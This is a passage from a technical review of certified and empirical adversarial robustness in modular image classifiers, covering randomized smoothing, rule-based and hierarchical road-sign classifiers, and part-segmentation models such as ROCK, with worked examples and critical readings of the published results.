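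The rules are specific to road signs. Gürel and colleagues acknowledge that experts must write new rules for each application, and that there is probably no universal way to do this. For an animal or a piece of furniture, the experts would have to decide which features are necessary and which are sufficient, but many objects have few features that are strictly either. For example, a chair can be missing a leg, and a dog may be facing away from the camera.

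## Classifiers with proven bounds

KEMLP's scores hold only for the attacks the researchers ran, whereas a certificate, the kind of proof behind certified accuracy, covers every change to an image up to a stated size.

Researchers have built two kinds of modular classifier around such proofs. One sorts images by a feature that is hard to alter, such as the shape of a sign, and then chooses among the remaining labels. The other applies logical rules to many detectors, much as KEMLP does, but also calculates how much an attack could change the result. Researchers have reported better certified results for both kinds than for a single network, though the gains on road signs are mostly small and some of the published figures are hard to reconcile with the method used.

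### Randomized smoothing

Most of these proofs use the version of randomized smoothing that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019. A smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image and adds random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each copy. An ordinary network labels all the copies, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much. Let p_A be the share of copies that receive the winning label and p_B the share that receive the runner-up. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After a change of ℓ₂ size r, meaning that the squared changes to all the colour values add up to r²:

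- p_A is still at least Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ )
- p_B is still at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ ).

The label is safe until these two limits meet, which gives the certified radius

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and 10% "yield". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If the split were 60 to 40, R would be 0.13.

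The formula holds for any network and any attack within the radius, including white-box attacks, but the radius is small. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, and a change of size 0.64 spread evenly over them alters each by about 3 out of 255. The usual test limit of 8/255 per value allows an ℓ₂ size of up to 1.74. A sticker that covers 50 pixels and shifts their colours by half the range has a size of about 6, so the certificates in this section give no protection against stickers.

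Sampling also limits the radius. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so researchers estimate it from noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit. Even if 100,000 copies all receive the same label, researchers can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. A larger σ raises the cap, but the extra noise makes the images harder to recognise.

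### Detectors that no small change can fool

Eykholt and Prakash (2018), in *Designing Adversarially Resilient Classifiers using Resilient Feature Engineering*, asked what a modular classifier gains if its detectors already have guarantees. They call a classifier λ-resilient if it has no adversarial examples within a distance λ. Their two theorems concern a combiner G that receives only the detectors' outputs:

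- If a detector F is λ-resilient, so is G(F(x)).
- If detectors F₁ to Fₙ are all λ-resilient, so is G(F₁(x), …, Fₙ(x)).

The reasoning is simple. If an attack can't change any of the combiner's inputs, it can't change the label either.

The formal definition is slightly too weak for this argument. It counts an input as adversarial only if the classifier mislabels it but labels a nearby version correctly. A colour detector that is wrong about every image therefore has no adversarial examples, even if a tiny change can switch its answer from blue to yellow, which could change the combiner's label. The theorems hold if "resilient" means that the output stays the same under every change up to λ, which smoothing guarantees.

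Even with this correction, the theorems show only that the combination resists an attack if every detector does, so they don't make a set of fragile detectors robust. The modular design may still help, because a simple feature may be easier to protect than a full label. Eykholt and Prakash suggest that a colour detector might only need to compute the most common colour, but they expect that a shape detector may need a neural network, which would then need its own certificate.

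Their example uses nine American road signs and two detectors, for dominant colour and shape. A red octagon must be a stop sign, and a blue square must be a hospital sign. A yellow diamond could be "left turn ahead" or "right turn ahead", so the combiner returns both. An ordinary classifier can then choose between them. The probabilities it gives to labels the combiner ruled out are set to zero, and the rest are scaled up to add to 1.

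Suppose an attack on a stop sign makes the ordinary classifier give "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.80 and "stop" 0.15. The detectors allow only "stop", so the attack fails. Now suppose an attack on a left-turn sign makes the classifier give "right turn" 0.6, "stop" 0.3 and "left turn" 0.1. The detectors rule out "stop", which raises "right turn" to 0.86, and the attack succeeds. The detectors limit which mistakes an attacker can cause, but an attacker can still make the classifier confuse signs that share a colour and shape.

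Eykholt and Prakash did not build the system. Their guarantee also excludes inputs for which no label is correct, which they call nonsense inputs, so it does not cover an attacker who makes the system report a stop sign in a picture of a dog.

### Choosing a branch first

*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built on the same principle. A first network, the root, sorts the image into a group, such as circular or triangular signs. The image then goes to a leaf, a classifier that can return only the labels in that group.

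Take a 50 km/h sign. Suppose the root's answer, "circular", has a certified radius of 0.40, and the leaf's answer has one of 0.52.

1. If the attacker's change is smaller than 0.40, the root still answers "circular".
2. The sign therefore goes to the leaf for circular signs, which has no label for a stop sign or a yield sign. The attacker can only hope for another circular sign, such as 80 km/h.
3. Since the change is also smaller than 0.52, the leaf still answers "50".
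4. Between 0.40 and 0.52, the leaf's certificate still holds but the root's does not. The sign may go to the triangular branch, where every available label is wrong.

The certified radius of the whole system is therefore the smaller of the two, 0.40. Adding levels can't raise it above the smallest certified radius of any decision along the path.

A wrong decision at the root is worse than a wrong detector in KEMLP, because no later step can override it. If the root mistakes a worn stop sign for a circular one, the system can't return "stop". A certificate can't correct this error, because it proves only that the root's answer is stable. It may even guarantee that the sign stays in the wrong branch.

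Having fewer labels at the leaf can increase the certified radius. Suppose an ordinary smoothed network with σ = 0.5 labels 70% of the noisy copies "50", 20% "stop" and 6% "80". Its certified radius is 0.34. Once the root has ruled out "stop", the runner-up is "80" with 6%, and the radius rises to 0.52. If the 20% had gone to "80" instead, ruling out "stop" would not have changed the radius. The groups are therefore most useful when they separate labels that the network tends to confuse.

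Discarding labels from an existing network in this way can't reduce the leaf's radius, but training a new network for each group can, because the new network may classify a particular image with less confidence. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that retraining lowered the radius for many individual signs, so they used the existing network in their main tests.

With enough features, each group would contain only one label. The leaves would then have an infinite radius, and the label would depend entirely on the feature decisions, as in Eykholt and Prakash's design.

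### Tests on small images

Before turning to road signs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the design on two standard collections of small images, using adversarial training and projected gradient descent rather than certificates. The attacker first tried to make the root choose the wrong group, then attacked the leaf if that failed.

For CIFAR-10, the root of the hierarchy separated living things from vehicles. The hierarchy had 85.37% clean accuracy and 45.46% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 83.68% and 38.77% for a single network that Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained in a similar way. However, the published benchmark for that training method was 44.72% robust accuracy, less than one point below the hierarchy. All three robust accuracies are far below the 75.28% of the best monolithic classifier today.

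Measured separately under attack, the leaf for vehicles was right 69.04% of the time and the leaf for living things 40.78% of the time. If the root made no errors, their combined accuracy on the whole test set would be about 52%. The actual accuracy is almost seven points lower because the attacker can also target the root.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the hierarchy did worse than the single network in the main comparison, with 84.72% robust accuracy against 87.13%. An appendix lists a single network with 82.35%, so whether the hierarchy does better or worse depends on which single network it is compared with. An algorithm formed the groups by clustering the network's internal features, and one group contained the digits 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that these may not have been the best groups for robustness.

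### Reading a sign's shape with a laser

For road signs, the root used LiDAR instead of the camera. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in space. A sticker changes a sign's colours but hardly changes its shape. Chandrasekaran and colleagues scanned signs made of different materials with a real LiDAR scanner and found that stickers did not affect the point clouds.

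Cropping and labelling signs from recordings made by a car in Karlsruhe took about 40 hours and produced 3,138 images with matching point clouds. The root recognised each sign's shape correctly in 98.01% of test cases. Each leaf was a smoothed network that used the camera image. The table compares these leaves with a smoothed network that chooses among all 43 German sign types.

| Signs | σ | Average radius, single network | Average radius, hierarchy | Certified accuracy, single network | Certified accuracy, hierarchy |
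|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 0.25 | 1.083 | 1.090 | 77.74% | 79.25% |
| | 0.5 | 1.620 | 1.642 | 56.54% | 58.39% |
| | 1.0 | 2.327 | 2.400 | 31.69% | 35.47% |
| Triangular | 0.25 | 1.107 | 1.127 | 71.60% | 76.45% |
| | 0.5 | 1.641 | 1.659 | 50.67% | 58.94% |
| | 1.0 | 2.223 | 2.233 | 20.41% | 32.78% |

The radius hardly changes. For circular signs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain that the runner-up is usually another circular sign, so ruling out the other shapes makes little difference. Certified accuracy improves more, by 2 to 4 points for circular signs and 5 to 12 for triangular ones. But they note in a footnote that the hierarchy and the single network have comparable overall certified accuracy, so these gains within groups do not clearly improve the complete system.

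The root has no certificate in this experiment. The proof covers only the leaf and assumes that the attacker can't affect the LiDAR. By altering the point clouds digitally, Chandrasekaran and colleagues made a shape classifier output "triangle" in 98% of attempts and "circle" in 91%. On a real sign, these changes would alter the depth by up to 1.2 cm for the triangle and 3.1 cm for the circle. They consider such changes visible and exclude them. Someone who can reach a sign to put stickers on it could perhaps also attach something a centimetre thick, but the researchers did not test the attack physically.

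In this comparison, the hierarchy also has a second sensor that the single network lacks, so any improvement could come entirely from the extra information in the point cloud. A fairer baseline would be a single network that receives both the camera image and the point cloud.

A small further test used the car's location and a street map to narrow the circular signs to speed limits. This increased the radius considerably more than shape alone did, but the system could never recognise a sign put up in an unexpected place.

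Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested the design on identifying 1,172 speakers by voice, with a smoothed root that first classified the voice as male or female. The average radius for female speakers rose from 0.1233 to 0.2554 at σ = 0.025, while certified accuracy stayed almost the same (88.80% and 89.62%). Unless the radius and σ use different scales, these figures are not proven bounds, because 0.2554 is about ten times σ. By the smoothing formula, a radius that large requires noise to change the label in only about one copy in 10²⁴, which no feasible amount of sampling could establish. The average road-sign radii at σ = 0.25 are also doubtful, though less so, since they are about 4.3σ and 100,000 samples support at most 3.8σ.

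### Rules over certified detectors

In a hierarchical classifier, each decision depends on the one before it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) instead uses all the detectors at once and calculates the worst result that an attack on all of them could produce.

They smooth each detector separately. If a detector's average output over the noisy copies is p, a change of size r can't move it outside the range

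Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ) to Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ )

The combiner is a Markov logic network, a set of logical rules with weights. It considers every possible combination of facts, such as "stop sign, no octagon, the word STOP", whereas KEMLP's combiner takes each detector's yes or no as given. The network scores each combination by how well it fits the detectors' probabilities and how many rules it satisfies. The probability of a stop sign is the total score of the combinations that include one, divided by the total for all combinations.

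Yang and colleagues give an example of how this can guarantee a label when the label's own detector can't. Under attack, the stop-sign detector's probability is guaranteed to stay above only 0.3, which is too low to guarantee the label. But the probabilities from the detectors for the word STOP and for the octagon are guaranteed to stay above 0.9. The rules "a stop sign is an octagon" and "the word STOP means a stop sign" connect these two detectors to the stop-sign label.

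Suppose each rule has a weight of 3, so that breaking it divides a combination's score by e³, or about 20. With all three detectors at their lowest values, the totals are

stop sign: 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.1/20) = 0.272

no stop sign: 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9/20) = 0.102

The guaranteed probability of a stop sign is 0.272 / (0.272 + 0.102) = 0.73, and the label is certified. In this example, lowering any detector's output lowers the result, so the worst case is when all three are at their minimum.

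The rules help only because the other two detectors have better bounds. If an attack could push all three down to 0.3, the same calculation would give 0.17, which is worse than the stop-sign detector alone. As in Eykholt and Prakash's theorems, the detectors must already resist the attack, but here strong detectors can make up for a weak one.

This approach does not assume that the detectors fail independently, an assumption that was the main weakness of KEMLP's theorem. The calculation assumes the attacker can push every detector to its worst value at once, even if no single change to the image could do that. The true worst case may therefore be milder than the bound.

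With more rules, it isn't obvious which direction is worst for each detector, because raising its output may support a label through one rule and weaken it through another. Yang and colleagues proved that finding the exact answer is at least as hard as counting all the weighted combinations, a problem with no known efficient solution, so they compute a bound that may be looser than necessary. The label's probability is one total divided by another, so its logarithm is the difference between the logarithms of the two totals. They add the same adjustable terms to both logarithms and bound the two sums separately. With suitable settings of these terms, each sum only rises or only falls as any one detector's output increases, so its extremes lie at the ends of the detectors' ranges. Every setting they use gives a valid bound, and a search picks the tightest one it finds.

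### Results on road signs

Yang and colleagues used the same 12 German sign types as KEMLP and added 13 detectors for attributes such as an octagonal border. The table shows certified accuracy for a smoothed single network and for the system with rules.

| σ | System | Size 0.12 | Size 0.25 | Size 0.50 | Size 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | single network | 90.8 | 87.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | with rules | 96.0 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 24.2 |
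| 0.25 | single network | 89.6 | 88.4 | 71.6 | 0.0 |
| | with rules | 93.4 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 49.2 |
| 0.50 | single network | 84.0 | 80.2 | 73.2 | 61.7 |
| | with rules | 89.3 | 85.4 | 75.5 | 62.5 |

The largest differences are where the single network scores zero. It scores zero there because sampling can't certify any image against perturbations larger than 3.8σ, which is 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Yang and colleagues present these zeros as cases in which the designer has underestimated the attacker and chosen too small a σ.

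It is harder to see how the rules could certify images there. At σ = 0.12 and size 1.00, the formula guarantees only that a detector's output of 0.9999 stays above about 0.000002. The attacker could therefore set all the detectors to 0.5, whichever sign is in the image. The combiner would receive the same inputs for a stop sign and a yield sign, and couldn't return the correct label for both. Part of the explanation may be that Yang and colleagues count an image as certified if the correct label's probability stays above 0.5. If the rules allow two labels to exceed 0.5 at once, meeting that threshold doesn't guarantee that the correct label has the highest probability.

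It is safer to compare the systems using the best σ for each one at each attack size. The rules then raise certified accuracy from 90.8% to 96.0% at size 0.12, from 88.4% to 91.0% at 0.25, from 73.2% to 75.5% at 0.50 and from 61.7% to 62.5% at 1.00. The gain shrinks as the attack grows, probably because larger changes weaken the attribute detectors' bounds as well.

Certifying one image with 25 detectors took 5.39 seconds. That is fast enough to evaluate a system in advance, but too slow for a moving car that has to certify each sign as it appears. Using more detectors also requires stricter estimates from the same samples, because keeping the overall chance of a false certificate at 0.1% limits each of 25 detectors to about 0.004%.

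### Smoothing the complete system

CARE, by Zhang and colleagues, also combines a main classifier with attribute detectors and weighted rules, but it certifies the detectors and the combiner together by smoothing them as one large classifier. Every noisy copy of the image passes through the whole system, and the votes on the final label go into the standard radius formula.

The certificate covers every change within the radius, whatever its effect on individual detectors, so the detectors don't need separate bounds. It also allows only combinations of detector outputs that a real image can produce. But every detector must run on every noisy copy, so certifying one image with 50 detectors and 100,000 copies would take five million network runs.

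The combiner therefore has to be fast. Scoring every combination of 50 yes-or-no facts would take about 10¹⁵ evaluations for each copy. Zhang and colleagues instead train a graph neural network to approximate the result. Its nodes represent labels and attributes, and its links represent rules, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of rules. Training alternates between fitting this network to the rules and adjusting the rules' weights. The approximation may reduce accuracy, but it can't invalidate the certificate, because the smoothing formula holds for any classifier.

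CARE uses several kinds of rules, including attribute rules such as "a panda is furry", hierarchy rules such as "a dalmatian is a dog", and exclusion rules such as "no animal is both a panda and a dolphin". Zhang and colleagues took the animal attributes from the Animals with Attributes dataset and the hierarchy from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Reusing these sources greatly reduces the work of writing rules, but this is possible only for subjects that someone has already catalogued.

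Their headline results on images compare CARE with the best earlier certified defences:

| Images | Size of change (ℓ₂) | Best earlier defence | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Words from a fixed list | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Road signs | 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |

The gain on road signs is again small. The gains on animals and words are much larger than the gains on signs that Chandrasekaran and colleagues found, or that Yang and colleagues found with the best σ for each system. Words probably benefit most because their rules specify which letter belongs in each position. If the system misreads one letter, the others often still match only one word on the list. Road signs have less of this redundancy, and the single network already does well on them.

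The animal result is the more important one for ordinary photographs, where no official specification exists. A change of size 2.0 is still small on a large image. Spread evenly over 224 × 224 pixels, it alters each colour value by about 1.3 out of 255.

Zhang and colleagues argue that CARE's extra networks alone don't explain its advantage, because earlier ensembles without rules improved certified robustness only marginally. The advantage could still come from the rules, the attribute labels, or both.

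COLEP, the later system by Kang and colleagues, replaces the Markov logic network with probabilistic circuits, which need less computation to give exact answers. It also uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Its guarantee under attack concerns how often the set includes the correct label, so it isn't comparable with the certified accuracies above. A system can meet such a guarantee by returning more labels, but a set that contains both "stop" and "speed limit 50" would be of little use to a car.

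## Objects recognised from segmented parts

Most objects lack the official designs that road signs have and the kind of existing attribute dataset that CARE used for animals. But most have parts that anyone can outline in a photograph, such as a dog's head, body, feet and tail.

Some classifiers first segment an object into parts, then predict its class from the segmentation alone. With adversarial training, they have a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than single networks of similar size. Without adversarial training, the most carefully tested one scores 0% under AutoAttack, as a single network does. Most of the benefit comes from the part labels rather than the division into modules, and a single network can learn from the same labels.

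### How outlines become a label

The system of Sitawarin and colleagues has two stages. The first is a segmenter, a network that assigns each pixel to a part or to the background. For K parts, it produces K + 1 masks, each giving every pixel a score. Parts are specific to a class, so a bird's head and a reptile's head have separate masks.

The second stage is a tiny classifier that receives only the masks. The "downsampled" version converts the scores at each pixel to values between 0 and 1, shrinks each mask to a 4 × 4 grid, and passes the grids to a three-layer network. Without the conversion, an attacker could give a few pixels scores large enough to outweigh all the others.

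The "bounding-box" version reduces each part to five numbers:

- a score s for how strongly the part appears on the object
- the vertical and horizontal position of its centre, c₁ and c₂
- its vertical and horizontal spread, σ₁ and σ₂, which stand in for height and width.

If p(h) is the share of the part's mask that lies in row h, then

c₁ = Σ p(h) × h

σ₁ = √( Σ p(h) × (h − c₁)² )

The horizontal values use columns in the same way. The score s is the average of the part's mask over the image, with more weight on pixels that probably belong to the object.

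Suppose half of a wheel's mask lies in row 6 and half in row 8, so its centre is 7 and its spread is 1. If an attacker moves a tenth of the mask to row 27, the centre shifts only to 9, but the spread rises to about 6. The classifier therefore still depends on the segmenter being right almost everywhere, even though, with 40 parts, it would receive only 200 numbers instead of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image.

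The whole system has 26.7 million parameters. Sitawarin and colleagues compare it with ResNet-50, a widely used monolithic network with 25.6 million, so size can't explain much of any difference in performance between the two.

### Two stages, one training run

The system is modular in structure, but its stages learn together. For adversarial training, an attack first finds the altered image x\* that maximises the label error, and training then minimises the joint loss given earlier on that image:

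loss = (1 − c) × label error on x\* + c × part error on x\*

The segmenter is therefore trained to outline parts in images designed to make the final label wrong. Gürel and colleagues instead trained KEMLP's detectors separately and on unaltered images.

Sitawarin and colleagues also used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy. Here x\* is the altered image that changes the predicted probabilities the most, and the loss is

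(1 − c) × label error on x + c × part error on x\* + β × (difference between the predictions for x and x\*)

A larger β generally makes the network more robust and less accurate on clean images.

### Results on three datasets

The experiments needed photographs with outlined parts, which ruled out the usual benchmarks. Part-ImageNet has 24,095 images in 11 broad classes such as "reptile" and "quadruped". Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, provided 29,728 cropped images to be classified as either people or vehicles. PASCAL-Part provided 3,662 images in five classes.

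The table gives percentage accuracy, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 8/255. For Cityscapes, Sitawarin and colleagues had to leave out the targeted attacks, one of which needs at least four classes.

| Training | Model | Part-ImageNet, clean | robust | Cityscapes, clean | robust | PASCAL-Part, clean | robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 74.7 | 37.7 | 79.5 | 68.4 | 47.1 | 37.8 |
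| | Downsampled | 85.6 | 39.4 | 94.8 | 70.2 | 49.6 | 38.5 |
| | Bounding-box | 86.5 | 39.2 | 94.2 | 69.9 | 52.2 | 38.5 |
| TRADES | ResNet-50 | 90.6 | 7.7 | 96.7 | 52.5 | 80.2 | 12.6 |
| | Downsampled | 90.9 | 19.8 | 97.1 | 62.5 | 83.1 | 29.9 |
| | Bounding-box | 90.8 | 24.1 | 97.1 | 63.0 | 88.5 | 29.5 |

In the PGD half of the table, Sitawarin and colleagues chose part models about as robust as ResNet-50, and these were 3 to 15 points more accurate on clean images. In the TRADES half, they tried to match clean accuracy instead, and the part models were 10 to 17 points more robust.

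Part models improve robustness most where ResNet-50 does badly. At about 90.7% clean accuracy on Part-ImageNet, ResNet-50 has almost no robustness, and the bounding-box model triples it to 24.1%. The gap is much smaller between the most robust versions of each design. ResNet-50 reached 37.7%, and the part models built on the same base network and trained on the same images reached at most about 40%. Part models therefore mainly reduce how much clean accuracy is lost in gaining robustness. A ResNet-50 trained with TRADES to 85.7% clean accuracy is only 27.1% robust, while the downsampled model in the table is 39.4% robust at 85.6% clean accuracy.

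When Sitawarin and colleagues left out adversarial training, ResNet-50 had 92.9% clean accuracy, the downsampled model 95.2% and the bounding-box model 95.4%. All three had 0.0% robust accuracy, so classifying through named parts gave no protection at this attack size.

### Attacking the segmenter

An attacker who knows the design might do better by going after the outlines first. Sitawarin and colleagues tried this in two ways.

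One attack tried to raise both the label error and the part error, and it became less effective as it put more weight on the parts. Ordinary PGD reduced the downsampled model's accuracy on Part-ImageNet to 45.4%, while an attack with 90% of its weight on the parts reduced it only to 57.5%. Distorting the part outlines uses up some of the permitted change to the image without necessarily changing the label.

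The other attack first pushed the segmenter towards a wrong mask, such as that of an object from another class, and then used the result as the starting point for an attack on the label. The bounding-box model's accuracy was 45.7% under ordinary PGD, 43.3% under the best variant of this attack, and 39.2% under AutoAttack, which does not target the parts and follows the label error through both stages. No segmenter attack did better than AutoAttack on any of the three datasets.

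Sitawarin and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. Raising the attack size to 32/255 cut the downsampled model's accuracy to 1.1%. At the usual size, the model kept 71.0% accuracy against RayS, a black-box attack that needs no gradients, so gradients clearly helped the attacker. These checks make the system's robustness figures much more trustworthy than KEMLP's, because the attacks covered the segmenter and classifier together.

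The segmenter resists attack only because of adversarial training. When PGD targeted the outlines directly, models without this training assigned fewer than 10% of pixels correctly, while those with it assigned more than 60% correctly.

Successful attacks on an adversarially trained model tend to change the labels of the segmented parts but leave their shapes intact. The segmenter still finds a head-shaped region where the head is, but assigns it to the wrong kind of animal. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that the shapes are harder to manipulate than the labels. The design is weak here because each part label belongs to an object class, so labelling a part also identifies the object, and an attacker can concentrate on that step.

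### Labels or modules

Sitawarin and colleagues ran several experiments that help separate the effect of the part labels from the effect of the modular structure. The table shows results on Part-ImageNet for models that were all adversarially trained with PGD.

| Model | Extra labels in training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 74.7 | 37.7 |
| Downsampled | none | 76.9 | 39.6 |
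| Downsampled | outlines of whole objects | 83.5 | 39.2 |
| Downsampled | outlines of parts | 85.6 | 39.4 |
| Bounding-box | none | 78.1 | 39.9 |
| Bounding-box | outlines of parts | 86.5 | 39.2 |
| Two-headed | outlines of parts | 85.7 | 39.4 |

Setting the part error to zero and leaving everything else unchanged trains a part model without part labels. Robust accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, while clean accuracy fell by more than eight points. So the part labels raise clean accuracy, and the structure adds about two points of robust accuracy and two to three of clean accuracy.

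Even those few points may not come from the division into stages. The segmenter uses a ResNet-50 as its base but adds layers designed for segmentation, and these might also help an undivided network.

The two-headed model is the opposite case, a network trained with part labels but without a modular bottleneck. It has separate outputs for the parts and the class, both computed from the same internal features, and the class output does not take the masks as input. This model does as well as the downsampled one, so the part labels seem to help by shaping what the network learns, and it makes little difference whether the network then predicts the class from the parts.

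These experiments used PGD training, so they don't show how much of the 16-point gain in robust accuracy under TRADES comes from the labels, although a network with higher clean accuracy can give up more of it for robustness.

Two other results suggest that the models make little use of how parts fit together. Shrinking each mask to a single number, which discards all positional information, gave 83.9% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy, the same as the 4 × 4 grid with the same training settings. Outlines of whole objects gave about three quarters of the gain in clean accuracy that part outlines did. Much of what the network learns from the labels may be which pixels belong to the object.

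The rule that the classifier never sees the image seems worth keeping. When Sitawarin and colleagues gave it the image along with the masks, clean accuracy fell to between 72.7% and 82.6%, depending on c, and robust accuracy was at best unchanged. The classifier could in principle have learned to ignore the image, and they could not explain why it didn't.

The base network matters about as much as the part labels. An undivided EfficientNet-B4, which is similar in size to ResNet-50, reached 83.1% clean and 37.1% robust accuracy without part labels. Adding parts raised these to 88.4% and 41.4%.

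### What the labels cost

Outlining every part of every object by hand takes far longer than naming the object, which Sitawarin and colleagues regard as the main limitation of their approach. They tried coarser labels. On Part-ImageNet, labelling each part with a rectangle gave 84.1% clean and 39.7% robust accuracy, and labelling only its centre point gave 82.6% and 39.7%. Both are close to the results with full outlines. On the much smaller PASCAL-Part, rectangles reduced clean accuracy by 11 percentage points.

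Sitawarin and colleagues saved more labelling work by using pseudo-labels. They trained a segmenter on 2,000 images with hand-drawn parts, then used it to outline the parts in the other 18,000 training images. A part model trained on this mixture had 84.9% clean and 39.8% robust accuracy, almost the same as one trained on 20,000 hand-labelled images. With the 2,000 hand-drawn labels alone, clean accuracy was 78.7%.

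Doubling the training set with ordinary ImageNet photographs raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 37.7% to 41.9%, a larger gain than part labels would have given it. The part model, with hand-drawn labels for only 5% of its images, reached 44.5%. Someone who mainly wants robustness might therefore do better to collect more images before adding part labels.

### Shape and texture

Part models are supposed to be more robust because they rely on shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet depend heavily on texture, while people depend more on shape. Small pixel changes can easily alter fine texture, so a network that recognised a cat by its outline instead of its fur should be harder to fool.

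Sitawarin and colleagues tested this by repainting photographs in other styles, which changes the texture but keeps the shapes. Averaged over ten training runs, ResNet-50 labelled 40.6% of these images correctly, the downsampled model 44.7% and the bounding-box model 45.7%. Both part models also did better than ResNet-50 on objects against unusual backgrounds (65.1% for both, compared with 58.6%) and on images with noise, blur or bad weather (about 85.5%, compared with 82.3%).

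However, these models had no adversarial training, and AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of such models to 0%. Relying a little more on shape helps with unfamiliar images, but evidently doesn't stop an attacker who can calculate which pixels to change.

### ROCK and its rules about connected parts

*Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents ROCK, a system that takes the arrangement of an object's parts into account. It is inspired by a psychological theory that people recognise an object by dividing it into components and noting how these fit together.

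ROCK's segmenter learns from part labels only. A fixed procedure, the judgment block, then scores every category:

1. It takes the masks for that category's parts and gives each pixel the name of the strongest part, unless the background is stronger than all of them together.
2. For each part it keeps only the largest connected region, which removes stray patches.
3. It checks a list of rules about which parts should touch, such as a bird's head and torso.
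4. For each rule that holds, it adds up the segmenter's confidence over the pixels of the two parts.
5. It takes a weighted average over the rules, in which links that are common in the training images count for more.

The category with the highest score becomes the label. If N is how often a link occurs in the training images and P is the confidence from step 4, the score is

score = Σ (N × P, for the rules that hold) / Σ (N, for all the category's rules)

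Suppose the head–torso link occurs in 800 training images of birds and the torso–wing link in 200. In a new photograph, the confidence adds up to 60 for the first pair and 50 for the second. The score for "bird" is (800 × 60 + 200 × 50) / 1,000 = 58. If an attack inserts a thin strip of background between the head and the torso, the head–torso link fails and the score drops to 10, although the segmenter still labels nearly every pixel correctly.

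The combiner's only learned parameters are these counts, and the segmenter is not trained on errors in the final label. In this respect ROCK is closer to KEMLP than to the jointly trained part models. It also has a similar problem to KEMLP, because each rule either holds or doesn't, and a standard gradient attack can't pass through that step.

### How ROCK did under attack

Li, Wang and colleagues designed five attacks to get around the judgment block. Four target the segmenter: one makes the correct parts less likely, one copies the parts of a different image, one turns everything into background, and one assigns a random part to each pixel. The fifth leaves out the yes-or-no test in step 3 and attacks the rest of the score. They ran AutoAttack with the gradients from whichever of the five had worked best.

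The tests used 8,609 images in 10 categories from Pascal-Part and 20,509 images in 125 categories from PartImageNet. The table compares ROCK with the best of three monolithic networks under AutoAttack. In the last two rows, every network had the most elaborate adversarial training tested.

| Images | Adversarial training | Attack size | Best monolithic network | ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-Part | no | 1/255 | 3.9% | 23.3% |
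| Pascal-Part | no | 2/255 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| PartImageNet | no | 0.5/255 | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| PartImageNet | no | 1/255 | 4.8% | 9.2% |
| Pascal-Part | yes | 8/255 | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| PartImageNet | yes | 8/255 | 14.2% | 17.3% |

Without adversarial training, ROCK has an advantage only against changes a quarter of the usual size or smaller. With adversarial training, its advantage is about three points at 8/255. The best monolithic network in that comparison is larger than ROCK, and giving ROCK an equally large base raised its scores to 33.1% and 20.4%. With plain PGD training, ROCK's lead over the best monolithic network shrinks to 1.3 points on both sets of images.

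ROCK's non-differentiable step could also make it look more robust than it is, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*. The warning carries some weight because Xiao Li, who led that work, was also one of the two lead authors on ROCK.

ROCK's own results give two reasons to take the warning seriously. The first involves SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients by making small random changes to the input and measuring how the score changes. On Pascal-Part, SPSA with changes of 8/255 left ROCK with 52.3% accuracy and the monolithic networks with about 10%. But AutoAttack reduced ROCK to 5.7% with changes a quarter as large. SPSA is evidently a weak attack against ROCK, so the wide gap is little evidence of ROCK's robustness.

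The second reason is that much of the measured gain comes from the step that gradients can't pass through. Li, Wang and colleagues removed ROCK's components one at a time and attacked what was left with PGD at 1/255 on Pascal-Part, without adversarial training. A segmenter that labelled only whole objects kept 14.4% accuracy. Labelling parts and summing their confidences for each category raised this to 19.4%. Adding the rules about links raised it to 27.5%, and weighting them raised it to 28.2%. PGD could attack the first two versions directly, but the third includes a yes-or-no test that blocks gradients, so some of the extra eight points may reflect a weaker attack.

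None of the five attacks uses the method from the bird example, where a narrow gap between two parts breaks the most important link. The segmenter works on a grid of only 28 × 28 cells, so a gap one cell wide might be enough to break a link. An attack that searched for such gaps while building up the links of another category would be a harder test.

The rules also lower clean accuracy by about four points on Pascal-Part and three on PartImageNet, compared with the version that sums confidences. They can't be applied to an object without parts, such as a basketball. They wouldn't help against spoofing with a printed photograph of a dog either, because the dog's head is still attached to its torso in the photograph.

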